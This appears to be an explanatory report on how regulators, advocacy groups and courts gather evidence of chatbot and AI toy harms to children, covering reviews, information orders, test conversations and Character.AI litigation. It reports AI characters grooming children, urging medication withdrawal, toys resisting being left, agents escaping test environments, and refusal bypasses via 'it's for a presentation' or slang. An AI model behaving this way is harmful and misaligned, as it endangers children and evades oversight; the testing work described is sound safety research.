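The policy removes a risk of checking age but gives companies no new reason to check. Critics of COPPA's actual-knowledge test argue that it discourages checking. Suppose two general-audience chatbots have equal numbers of ten-year-old users. One company runs age prediction and produces a list of 8,000 accounts that probably belong to children under 13. The other does not check ages. A government lawyer would start with the first company's list, and the second company would have none to hand over. It is unsettled whether a probability score amounts to actual knowledge, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company not to create one.

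In the Sendit case, the birth dates that the app asked for also became evidence against its owner. Imgur never asked users for their birth dates. In the United States, a general-audience service could have used its ignorance of users' ages as a defence, but the ICO treated it as part of the offence.

British online safety law goes further. Unless a service uses "highly effective" age checks, it has to assume that children are using it, assess the risks to them and protect them, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A company therefore can't avoid these duties by not knowing its users' ages.

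There is a reasonable case for the American test. If companies were liable for every child they should have noticed, many would demand an ID or a selfie from everyone, and adults could no longer ask a chatbot about an illness or a divorce without identifying themselves. Congress wrote the test into the statute, so the FTC can't replace it by changing the Rule. Senators have repeatedly proposed a middle course that would also count knowledge a court could fairly infer from the circumstances. Under that test, a chatbot company whose logs were full of messages like "I'm 10" would find it harder to claim it didn't know children were using its product, even if no employee had read the messages.

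## Reviews of many services at once: design codes and information orders

A company that has never checked its users' ages has little evidence for a regulator to find, and if it is reviewed alone, it can claim that this is normal. That claim is weaker when the regulator asks a dozen companies the same question and most can answer it. Britain's ICO, the FTC and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, have all run reviews of this kind since 2024. The ICO looked at social media and video platforms, and the other two asked about chatbots.

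### How a review differs from a case

An enforcement case starts with a suspicion about one company. The regulator has to show that the company broke a particular rule, and the company can contest every step. In a review, the regulator checks the same things at a group of services, often chosen because many children use them, without accusing any of them. Staff compare the results and write to the companies that look worst, most of which would rather change a setting than face a case.

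Comparing services gives the regulator evidence. If a company claims that private profiles would ruin its service, the regulator can point to rivals that already have them. The regulator also learns which services to examine more closely, and the ICO's cases against Reddit and Imgur were part of the same programme as its review. But a company can change a setting after a letter from the regulator without admitting fault, and no court decides whether the old setting was unlawful, so other companies have no ruling to follow.

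### The ICO's Children's Code programme

In April 2024 the ICO began a programme to check how social media and video-sharing platforms were following the Children's Code. Staff opened accounts on 34 platforms, posing as children of different ages, and recorded the account settings and privacy information they were shown during sign-up. They did not interact with other users (ICO, *Children's Code Strategy progress update*, 2024). That August the ICO questioned 11 of the 34 platforms and threatened enforcement against any that did not comply with the law (ICO, *Social media and video sharing platforms put on notice*, 2024).

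The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (December 2025), which appears to be the latest progress report, gives the number of platforms as 32. The review focused on three default settings: who can see a child's profile, whether others can see the child's location, and whether the platform uses the child's data to choose advertisements.

The ICO had questions about privacy settings at 12 platforms. Soda, Vimeo and Wizz showed that their practice was already good. Dailymotion, Hoop, Twitch and Viber made the changes the ICO wanted, such as private profiles by default, and Vero and WeAre8 have made some of them. Triller is currently unavailable in the UK. BeFriend and Flickr changed their terms to admit only adults. This formally resolves the question of children's settings, but it protects children only if the platforms can keep them out.

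Thirteen of the 32 platforms let children share their location. Most of those the ICO contacted already had precise sharing off by default, and BeReal, Sendit, Soda and X made changes. X also stopped showing advertisements to children. The ICO estimates that the improvements had affected more than three million child users by October 2025, though the figure may count the same child more than once if they use several platforms.

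Sendit shows how much a review of settings can miss. The changes the ICO reported at Sendit concerned location. The FTC's complaint describes a test that turned up the app's alleged fake messages because the user posted a prompt and waited for replies. A reviewer who only opened an account and read its settings would have had no reason to suspect them.

The ICO made slower progress when it could learn less from a service's settings. In February 2025 it opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos, and sent the company an information notice. TikTok appealed, arguing that the notice concerned data used for artistic, academic, literary and journalistic purposes, which have special protection. TikTok does not have to hand over anything while the appeal is pending. With a recommendation system, as with a chatbot, what a child sees depends partly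 on what that child did before, and no settings page shows it. A chatbot maker might also use TikTok's argument to appeal an information notice.

The ICO asked six organisations how they estimate users' ages from behaviour. Only two used the estimates to remove under-13s. Their software analysed text that users had posted and sent suspicious accounts to a human reviewer. The ICO has also begun monitoring 17 platforms that appear to rely mainly on self-declared ages. Its chief executive, Paul Arnold, has since told platforms that there is "no excuse" for lacking effective checks, BusinessCloud reported.

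The December update also announced a review of 10 popular mobile games, covering the same three settings, and audits of educational technology suppliers. No findings from either appear to be public. The education audits could matter for chatbots because some of those suppliers now sell AI tutors.

Part of this method would work on chatbots. In an afternoon, a reviewer could open a child's account on 20 of them and record whether each one saves notes about the child, uses the chats for training or lets parents see anything. One account per age group is usually enough, because every new user of that age should get the same defaults. Sampling replies would take far longer. The ICO sampled none in this programme, and its decision on Snap's My AI cited no tests that the ICO had run.

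### The FTC's orders to seven chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the orders as part of a Section 6(b) study (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* cites media reports that some companies had released AI companions without properly assessing the risks to children. The examples included chatbots that might tell children how to do something violent or draw them into obscene role-play.

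The FTC defined companions broadly enough to cover general chatbots. A product counts if it uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for instance by offering educational advice. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered requests, most covering the period since January 2022. Companies had 45 days after receiving the order to answer, and a company official had to swear to the answers.

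Several requests reach things that no outside tester can see:

- **Testing.** For each materially different version, a company must give the release date, the harms it looked for, the thresholds the version had to meet and the job title of whoever approved it. It must also list the safeguards it considered and explain why it rejected any.
- **Configuration.** The company must identify the model behind each product and who developed it. For the 25 most popular characters in each age group, it must supply the standing instructions and filters.
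- **Monitoring.** The company must document every reply it has linked to harm, with the date, the user's age group and what it did next. It must also give figures on how often its chatbot produces sexual replies, broken down by age group.
- **Age limits.** The FTC wants to know which age checks each company used or rejected, and what happens when a user's message indicates that the user is a child.
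- **Data.** The company must explain how long it keeps a conversation after the user deletes it, which was the problem with Alexa's transcripts. It must also hand over any privacy impact assessments.

The FTC also asked for the number of complaints indicating that a user is or may be under 13. A company that reports a large number will find it harder to deny actual knowledge.

The FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of time spent in each age group. These are more useful than an average. If 90 of 100 teenagers use a chatbot for five minutes a day and the other 10 use it for four hours, the average is about 29 minutes, which is not close to any teenager's actual use. The 95th percentile is four hours, which shows that some teenagers use it heavily.

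The order also calls for a "representative sample" of chatbot replies, but only on listed subjects. Most of these concern what the product tells users about itself, such as its abilities and risks, its handling of data, and whether its characters are licensed professionals. The sample would therefore cover a reply in which a character claims to be a therapist, but probably not one encouraging a ten-year-old to skip meals. The company also chooses the sample, so the FTC reads the replies that the company considers representative.

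FTC staff may see more harmful replies in the complaints, which companies must hand over with users' identities removed, but only those that somebody noticed and reported. Some companies may be covered by a federal law that protects electronic communications, so the FTC told them not to disclose the contents of users' communications beyond what it had specifically requested. The order does not provide for staff to test the chatbots.

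No findings from the study appear to be public as of early December 2026. In June, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating, data was arriving and he expected to publish a report "sometime next year". These studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said the FTC had chosen only a few companies so that the report would come out before the industry had changed beyond recognition.

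Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats within months of receiving the FTC's order, so a report in 2027 will partly describe a product that children can no longer use. The FTC also promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so parents and other readers may struggle to compare the seven companies, even though the agency's staff will be able to see which one tests least.

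Ferguson defended studying chatbots before suing their makers, saying "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." He argued that the answers would show what consumers expect of chatbots, which would help the FTC judge whether a company's claims about them are false. Studying first is sensible for an agency that wants to win its cases, but it does little for children using the products in the meantime. By then, families and vulnerable adults had already filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI.

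### The FTC's wider investigation of AI companies

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers, though children were not the main concern. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

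Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, that on October 14 the agency sent the two companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It plans to send demands to other AI organisations later and to make senior executives testify. Unlike the 6(b) orders, these demands are part of an investigation that can end in a lawsuit.

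The request for marketing materials is the one most likely to matter for children, because it could cover any claims that a chatbot is safe for them. State attorneys general are already challenging such claims, and a group of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. The reporting on the FTC's demands doesn't mention samples of children's conversations or any plan to test the chatbots.

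### Australia's notices to companion chatbot makers

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked similar questions of smaller companies and published summaries of their answers within five months. On October 16, 2025, it sent legal notices to the makers of four companion apps, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, requiring them to explain how they had met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations from July to September that year. eSafety says that companies that fail to answer can face civil penalties and that it may publish summaries of their answers. It released the summaries in March 2026 as *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

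| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Share of models with no check on users' messages for self-harm | None | 22% | 50% | All |
| Tried to provoke harmful replies before users did (red-teaming) | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |
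| Confirmed user reports about self-harm, worldwide | 642 | 28 | 2 | No rule against it |

None of the four had robust age checks. Nomi had only seven employees and said they spent some of their time on safety. Chub AI blocked some content in Australia but had shown Australians a message suggesting that they use a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

The table is most useful for finding missing safeguards. Companies have little reason to falsely admit that they employ nobody to work on safety or never check messages for self-harm, so these answers are probably true. An investigator talking to Chub AI for a week could not have established as firmly that it had no self-harm filter, because a filter might have been present but failed to catch anything.

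The positive answers deserve less trust. Australia's regulator states that it did no technical testing of the companies' claims and does not comment on how well their tools work. It asked for each tool's error rate. Chub AI had no rate to report, Nomi had once recorded it for some tools but had stopped, and Chai answered with "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said that it measured its filters in other ways, including precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the filter flags). The published summary gives no figures for either, although recall would show what share of harmful messages got through.

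Counts of user reports are also poor guides to risk. Character.AI had 642 confirmed reports about self-harm and Nomi had two, but Character.AI has many more users and had staff to review their reports. A company can lower its count of confirmed reports by writing fewer rules. Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm, so a message encouraging it could not count as a breach.

The regulator found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm, but later in the published answers Chai describes passing such messages to a separate model that offers "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". These accounts are hard to reconcile, though Chai may have been describing a later change, since it was still introducing a system to redirect these messages. A tester could have checked whether Chai directed users to help by sending one message about self-harm.

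The other concerns Nomi's filters on its chatbot's replies. According to the text, 17 percent of Nomi's models had no tool to catch self-harm material in their replies, but the description of the accompanying chart gives the figure as 83 percent. Nomi's percentages fit a total of six models, so either one or five lacked the tool. Even the correct percentage would be hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations each model handles. Nomi's main model was among those with no filter for pornography in its replies, and a gap there could affect far more users than the same gap in a model few people use.

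After the notices, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and ended chat for under-18s there. According to a later eSafety statement, Chai stopped offering free chats in Australia and Nomi promised better age checks. eSafety also counts Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia as a result, but its own report dates the withdrawal to October 1, about two weeks before it sent the notices. The notices therefore didn't prompt the withdrawal, though earlier contact with the regulator may have. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States and had restricted minors elsewhere, so the notices were probably only one reason for its changes.

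The best evidence in the Australian report about what chatbots had told children came from a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. Of these, 79 percent had used an AI companion or a general AI assistant. Among those users, 3 percent, or about 46 children, said that one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. The same rate among the roughly two million Australian children who have used these products would be about 40,000 to 80,000 children, allowing for sampling error.

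The survey needed no cooperation from any company, and it included children who had lied about their age when signing up. But it relied on what the children remembered and how they understood the question, and the published figures don't show which chatbot gave the advice or what it wrote.

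## Test conversations by people posing as children

In a test conversation, an adult opens an account in the name of an invented child, talks to the chatbot and saves every reply. The saved replies show which chatbot gave bad advice and exactly what it wrote, details that a child answering a survey may not remember. The company doesn't have to help or even know, although testers who register false details may be breaking its terms. Utah's investigators tested Snap's My AI this way, and advocacy groups and journalists have run similar tests on companion apps, ChatGPT and talking toys.

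### How a test works

Testers first choose an age, which they can enter on the account or mention in conversation. The company applies restrictions based on the account age, while an age mentioned in conversation reaches the model only as text. If a chatbot flirts with a user whose account lists an age of 13, the company's restrictions have failed. If the account lists an age of 30 and the user types "I'm 13", the same reply shows only that the product didn't act on what the user typed.

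Testers also choose between a script and free conversation. With a script, testers send the same messages every time, so they can compare two chatbots, or one chatbot before and after an update. In free conversation, the tester responds to whatever the chatbot writes, as a child would. This turns up problems that nobody thought to write a script for, but another tester can't repeat the conversation exactly.

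Afterwards, coders read the transcripts and label harmful replies according to a written definition. The failure rate depends heavily on whether they count replies or whole conversations. If one of the 60 replies in a conversation is harmful, the rate is under 2 percent by replies and 100 percent by conversations.

Coders also disagree, so a careful study has two people label the same replies separately and reports how often they match. That percentage can mislead because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two coders give the same label to 85 percent of replies. If each calls half of the replies harmful, they would match 50 percent of the time by chance, so 85 percent is good. If each calls 10 percent harmful, they would match 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 85 percent means they hardly agree on which replies are harmful. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa,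 corrects for chance. It is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa is 0.70 in the first example and 0.17 in the second.

### Fifty characters on Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create characters that other users can talk to. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes how the advocacy group tested 50 of these characters with Heat Initiative, another advocacy group. The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and gave them hobbies and troubles, drawing partly on real children's documented experiences. One of the invented children, Olivia, told the characters she was 12, but her account gave her age as 13 because Character.AI did not accept younger children.

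For each child persona, the researchers picked ten characters likely to appeal to a child like that, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five. They dropped the 24 characters that gave only perfunctory replies. With the other 26, they held longer conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence or harm to the child or others, 58 mental health risks, and 44 racism or hate speech.

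The group published the full transcripts, so anyone can check its judgements. Some are hard to dispute, as when one character advised a 13-year-old with depression to stop taking her prescribed medication and coached her on hiding this from her parents.

The total of 669 is harder to interpret. The group counted excessive praise as grooming and failing to challenge a stereotype as hate speech, so the total combines very serious replies with fairly mild ones. The group did not report how many replies the characters gave overall, so the share that was harmful can't be calculated. It also doesn't mention a second coder in its account of the method. The researchers raised sensitive subjects in some conversations and waited for the character to do so in others, but the total does not separate the two. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised the researchers, wrote that they "hardly needed to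 search for" the harms, which the total cannot confirm, though the transcripts may.

Dropping the dull characters probably raised the count too. This is easier to defend, because a child would probably drop them as well.

### The same question twenty times

In July 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT, which was then running on GPT-4o. The group's report, *Fake Friend* (2025), describes three accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each child and sent them in conversations of up to two hours. They also took up some of ChatGPT's own suggestions for what to ask next. When it refused to answer, they could get round the refusal by claiming that the question was for a friend or a presentation.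 ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts.

The researchers then sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software send messages directly to a model. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies, or 53 percent, to be harmful. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. This is better than relying on one person, but a checker who can see the first label may accept it too readily, and the researchers did not report how often the reviewers agreed.

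The report's headline figure, that 53 percent of replies were harmful, mainly reflects which questions the researchers put on their list. They sent each of 60 prompts through the API 20 times. Only 36 prompts ever produced a harmful reply, and about 89 percent of the 720 replies to those prompts were harmful. Whether a reply was harmful therefore depended mostly on the question and very little on chance. Some questions were mild, such as whether picking at skin slows healing, and others asked outright for dangerous information.

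Replies to the same prompt were so alike that the 1,200 replies contain about as much information as 60 to 80 replies to different prompts would. The margin of error is therefore 11 to 13 percentage points either way, not the 3 points that 1,200 independent replies would give. Even this range assumes the prompts were a random sample of what troubled teenagers ask, which they were not.

The API requests also came without an account, so they carried no registered age, and the 53 percent figure doesn't show how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds. The conversations in the app do show this, and 45 prompts produced harmful responses there, compared with 36 through the API. The group suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make the model more compliant. The researchers had also pushed past refusals in the app, and most of their prompts there followed earlier messages on the same subject. Whatever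 the cause, an auditor who tested only the underlying model would have underestimated the risk in the app teenagers used.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, judged ChatGPT less harshly. It considered ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers and safer than chatbots built to play characters or romantic partners, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The two assessments are compatible because the harsher one concerns the worst questions a teenager might ask, while Common Sense Media compared whole products.

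### Talking toys

Testing a toy takes longer because someone has to speak to it. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published an annual toy safety report for four decades, tested its first AI toys in 2025. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four: FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Curio's Grok, Little Learners' Robot MINI and the Miko 3. The report found that the toys' safeguards varied and could fail entirely. Two toys tried to discourage the researchers from leaving. Kumma was the worst of the four. It explained how to light a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes, according to Combs (2025), and it introduced sexual ideas the researchers had not brought up.

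In 2026 the group tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's plastic bunny, talked explicitly about sex and explained where to look for knives in a house. The bunny's maker marketed it for children as young as three. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

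For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and the Miko 3, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. Its researchers asked set questions in some sessions and played freely in others, and rated 27 percent of the toys' replies inappropriate for children. Common Sense Media also surveyed parents whose children used AI toys, and only 4 percent reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. It concluded that the true rate was much higher than parents reported.

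That comparison doesn't work, because one figure is a share of replies and the other a share of parents. If 27 percent of replies in ordinary play were inappropriate, and each reply were independent, a child who heard 20 replies would have a 99.8 percent chance of hearing at least one inappropriate reply, so almost every family would have had the experience. Some parents certainly miss things, and a third of them were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate. Parents may also have been more lenient than the coders, and the set questions probably drew out more inappropriate replies than children's games do.

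### What parents get to see

Testers can also check the reports or alerts that some companies offer parents. Character.AI offered a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which characters. ParentsTogether Action found that sign-up did not include this option, so the teenager had to find it separately and add a parent's address. Even then, the parent of the 13-year-old with depression would have learned that she had spent an hour with a *Star Wars* character, but not that the character had told her to stop taking her medication.

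Common Sense Media found that the "parental insights" in toy apps, which are supposed to assess a child's development, were often inaccurate. Ropet claims that a safety setting called Minor Mode stops its robotic pet from taking new photos, but Daily Voice reports that the pet photographed a PIRG researcher while the mode was on.

Testing a self-harm alert requires two linked accounts, a child's and a parent's. The tester would send 100 messages that suggest self-harm from the child's account and record how many alerts reached the parent and how long each one took. The tester would also need to send ordinary messages, such as a complaint about homework, to count false alarms, because a parent who gets three a week will probably stop reading the alerts.

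### How many conversations are enough

These tests could find frequent problems with a few dozen conversations, but rare ones require many more. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly, a tester needs about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing a bad one. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would have a 37 percent chance of missing the problem (0.999^1000).

The same calculation in reverse shows what a clean test proves. If *n* conversations produce no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would give a clean result 5 percent of the time:

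(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Conversations, none harmful | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad conversations a day at that rate, out of 100,000 | Testers' time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 | 12.5 hours |
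| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 750 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 7,500 hours |

A test with one failure is still useful. The failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one bad conversation in 3,000 is consistent with a rate no higher than 0.16 percent. A company that publishes that result gives parents better evidence than one that reports no failures in 50 conversations.

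A rate per conversation also makes the risk to a regular user look small. A child who has five conversations a day has about 1,800 in a year. If one in 1,000 conversations were bad, that child would have an 84 percent chance of at least one bad conversation in that year.

People can't do much of this testing by hand. The 50 hours that ParentsTogether Action's researchers spent would cover 200 conversations of 15 minutes each. Another language model could play the child and hold 30,000 conversations in a day or so, but somebody would then have to label the results, probably with a third model, and check a sample of the labels. The model playing the child might also imitate a ten-year-old less well than an adult tester would.

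### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that each test conversation is an independent sample of the same product that children use. Chatbots violate this assumption in several ways.

Test accounts are usually new, while a child's account may hold months of saved notes that change the chatbot's replies. Testers could build up similar notes by using 100 accounts every day for three months, but the resulting 9,000 or so conversations would come from only 100 histories. If no account went wrong, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 percent on the share of accounts that go wrong, which is much weaker than the bound from 9,000 independent conversations.

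Long test conversations can also reveal failures that short ones miss. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's conversation about self-harm, ChatGPT gave its first harmful reply within two minutes, but the most serious ones came after more than an hour. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), on companion chatbots that people use for mental health support, reports a similar pattern. The characters at first discouraged the test user from abruptly stopping medication, but two of them eventually supported a plan to come off it under the chatbot's supervision. This is probably because the company's standing instructions stay the same length as the conversation grows, so they make up a shrinking share of the text from which the model generates its reply. If a chatbot tends to fail after 40 minutes, 3,000 conversations of 15 minutes each would miss the problem.

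Testers have to start their count of conversations again each time a chatbot is updated. If they take six months to hold 3,000 conversations, they may be mixing results from a dozen versions, some of which no longer exist. Testing a product that changes every week would take 3,000 conversations a week, which is full-time work for about 19 people.

Testers also don't write like children. Adults tend to send complete sentences and stay on one subject, while a nine-year-old may misspell half the words and keep changing the subject. A toy's speech recognition may transcribe a small child's words incorrectly, so the model receives something the child didn't say. Vocabulary can also greatly change the response. Character.AI's filter blocked a tester's description of self-harm and offered a helpline, but when she used a slang term for the same thing, the character replied that it sounded nice.

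### Are the tests fair to the companies?

A company can reasonably object that most children never ask the questions on a campaign group's list. For that reason, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures cannot show that half of all ChatGPT's answers to teenagers were harmful. The objection is much weaker against the claim that the safeguards failed when a teenager needed them.

Suppose children hold 100,000 conversations a day with a chatbot, 100 of them touch on self-harm, and 53 of those go badly. The company could truthfully report that 99.95 percent of conversations were fine, and testers who asked only about self-harm could truthfully report that more than half went wrong. The testers' figure is the relevant one for judging a self-harm safeguard, because the other 99,900 conversations don't test it. But to judge how likely the chatbot is to harm their child, a parent also needs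 to know how often such conversations happen, which only the company's logs or a survey of children can show.

Similarly, tricking a chatbot is a fair test if children are likely to use the same trick. Few children will get round safeguards if doing so takes pages of technical instructions. But any 13-year-old could claim that a question is for a school presentation, so a safeguard that gives way to that excuse provides little protection.

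Companies also respond that they have fixed the problem. This is sometimes true, but parents can't tell from a company's statement alone. Testing the toy again is an easy way to check. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma after PIRG's 2025 report and made changes following an internal safety audit. When PIRG retested it in 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process" after PIRG had tested its bunny, but the bunny failed again the next year.

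Retesting a chatbot with the old script is not enough, because the company can train it to refuse exactly the questions that a report has published. Testers should therefore keep some prompts secret and use them only after the company announces a fix.

Miko told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that its robot "outperforms leading general-purpose AI models" in its internal child-safety benchmarks. That is a low bar, because the robot is designed for children aged five to ten and the general models are not. Outsiders also can't assess the result without the benchmark's questions and scores. The independent evidence is mixed. PIRG's researchers found in 2026 that the Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation, but Common Sense Media rated 27 percent of replies inappropriate in a test of three toys that included the Miko 3.

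### What the tests changed

OpenAI, which supplied Kumma's model, responded the fastest, suspending FoloToy for policy violations within days of PIRG's 2025 report. It told Fox Business that its rules cover all developers who use its API, and that it monitors and enforces them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). The suspension shows that a supplier can act much faster than a regulator. It also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring either had missed what four or five people testing the toy found or had not led to action. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported a month later that Kumma was back on sale and that the terms of the suspension were not public.

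After the 2026 tests, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). Amazon then removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents*). NBC had easily coaxed a plush cat into describing historical atrocities in graphic detail. But Amazon's removals did not closely follow the test results. They included Miko's robots, although Miko says PIRG's report named it among the toys with the most consistent safeguards. Brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys there, and the advocacy group Fairplay has asked Amazon to make that process public.

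California and New York have gone beyond testing individual toys. Giella reports that California's four-year moratorium on certain chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on January 1, 2027, and that New York's five-year moratorium, which covers toys for children aged 12 and under, starts on February 22. Legislators could act on a handful of bad conversations because a ban on a whole category doesn't depend on any one toy's failure rate, while a regulator suing one company would need more.

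On October 14, 2026, 40 state attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case of Character.AI's maker. The notice quotes a test conversation by PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America in which a character posing as a therapist promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones 2026) contrasts this promise with the company's disclosure that it trains its models on users' interactions. By then the company was also offering users' private conversations for sale or license.

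The states used this kind of evidence well. The objection that testers' prompts are unrepresentative hardly matters here, because one transcript is enough to show that the chatbot made the promise, and nothing a tester asked could make it true. The notice reserves the states' right to challenge a sale, so the judge did not have to decide how much weight a test conversation deserves.

Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chats almost a year earlier, but the states argue in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the restrictions are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. ParentsTogether Action's older test transcripts are still some of the best public evidence of what children might encounter if that happened. They can't show how often the characters treated real children the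 same way, because adult researchers posed as all the children in the tests.

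## Stored chats as evidence: Character.AI

Character.AI holds the conversations that real children had with its characters, which the testers couldn't get. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). These logs are better evidence of what a chatbot told children than any test or survey. They also contain things the children had told nobody else, and in December 2026 the company auctioned them along with the rest of its business.

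### The families' lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after writing to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her complaint reproduced his messages with that chatbot and others based on the series. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also recounts the case, describing sexual conversations, a chatbot that encouraged him to engage only with it, and replies that echoed his suicidal thoughts.

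Juliana Peralta, who was 13, died in Colorado in November 2023. Police found the app open on her phone. Her parents sued in September 2025. *60 Minutes* reported that she had said 55 times that she intended to take her life, and that the app never alerted her parents.

Stored chats provide evidence that no test could, because they are dated records of both sides of a real child's conversations with a chatbot over months. But they can't settle whether the chatbot caused a death, because a child who was already in danger might have written the same things. The chats also come from the worst cases, so they don't show how common such conversations are. And a chat copied from a phone doesn't show how the chatbot was configured.

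On the day Garcia sued, almost a year after Juliana died, the company announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline when they type certain phrases.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case against Character.AI proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. The company asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users have a First Amendment right to receive information from AI (MLex, 2025). Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the company settled this case and several others in early 2026 for an undisclosed amount. Because of the settlements, no expert would explain in open court what the company's logs contained. Jones points out that nobody has publicly established whether Sewell's chats are still in the company's data or were used to train its models.

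### Kentucky's blacked-out figures

Several states began investigating after Garcia's lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General. Kentucky sued first, on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot, although Utah had included My AI in its suit against Snap six months earlier. Kentucky's complaint names the company and its founders, former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

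Kentucky had documents that the company had handed over to investigators, which the families' lawyers lacked when they first sued. The state alleges that the company tracked use by age group, including use by children under 13. If so, the company would struggle to deny actual knowledge that such children were using the product. But in the public version of its complaint, the state blacked out the entire next paragraph, which presumably contains the numbers. It also blacked out figures from March 2025, a count of chat threads, and most of the examples. One sentence still shows that several chatbots encouraged users to do something, but what they encouraged is blacked out.

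The state gave its reasons for sealing the full complaint in its motion. Kentucky law restricts what the attorney general may publish from an investigation, and the state had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. The state also argued that other companies might be reluctant to hand over documents without such assurances. It took no position on whether the passages should stay hidden, and reserved the right to challenge the company's confidentiality claims.

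Promising confidentiality probably gets investigators more documents, and nobody should publish a child's chats in a court filing without good reason. But a count of users under 13 identifies no child, so hiding it mainly protects the company. The attorney general told the public only that "tens of thousands" of Kentuckians actively use the service, including thousands under 18 (WKMS, 2026), which is too vague to be much use to parents and officials elsewhere.

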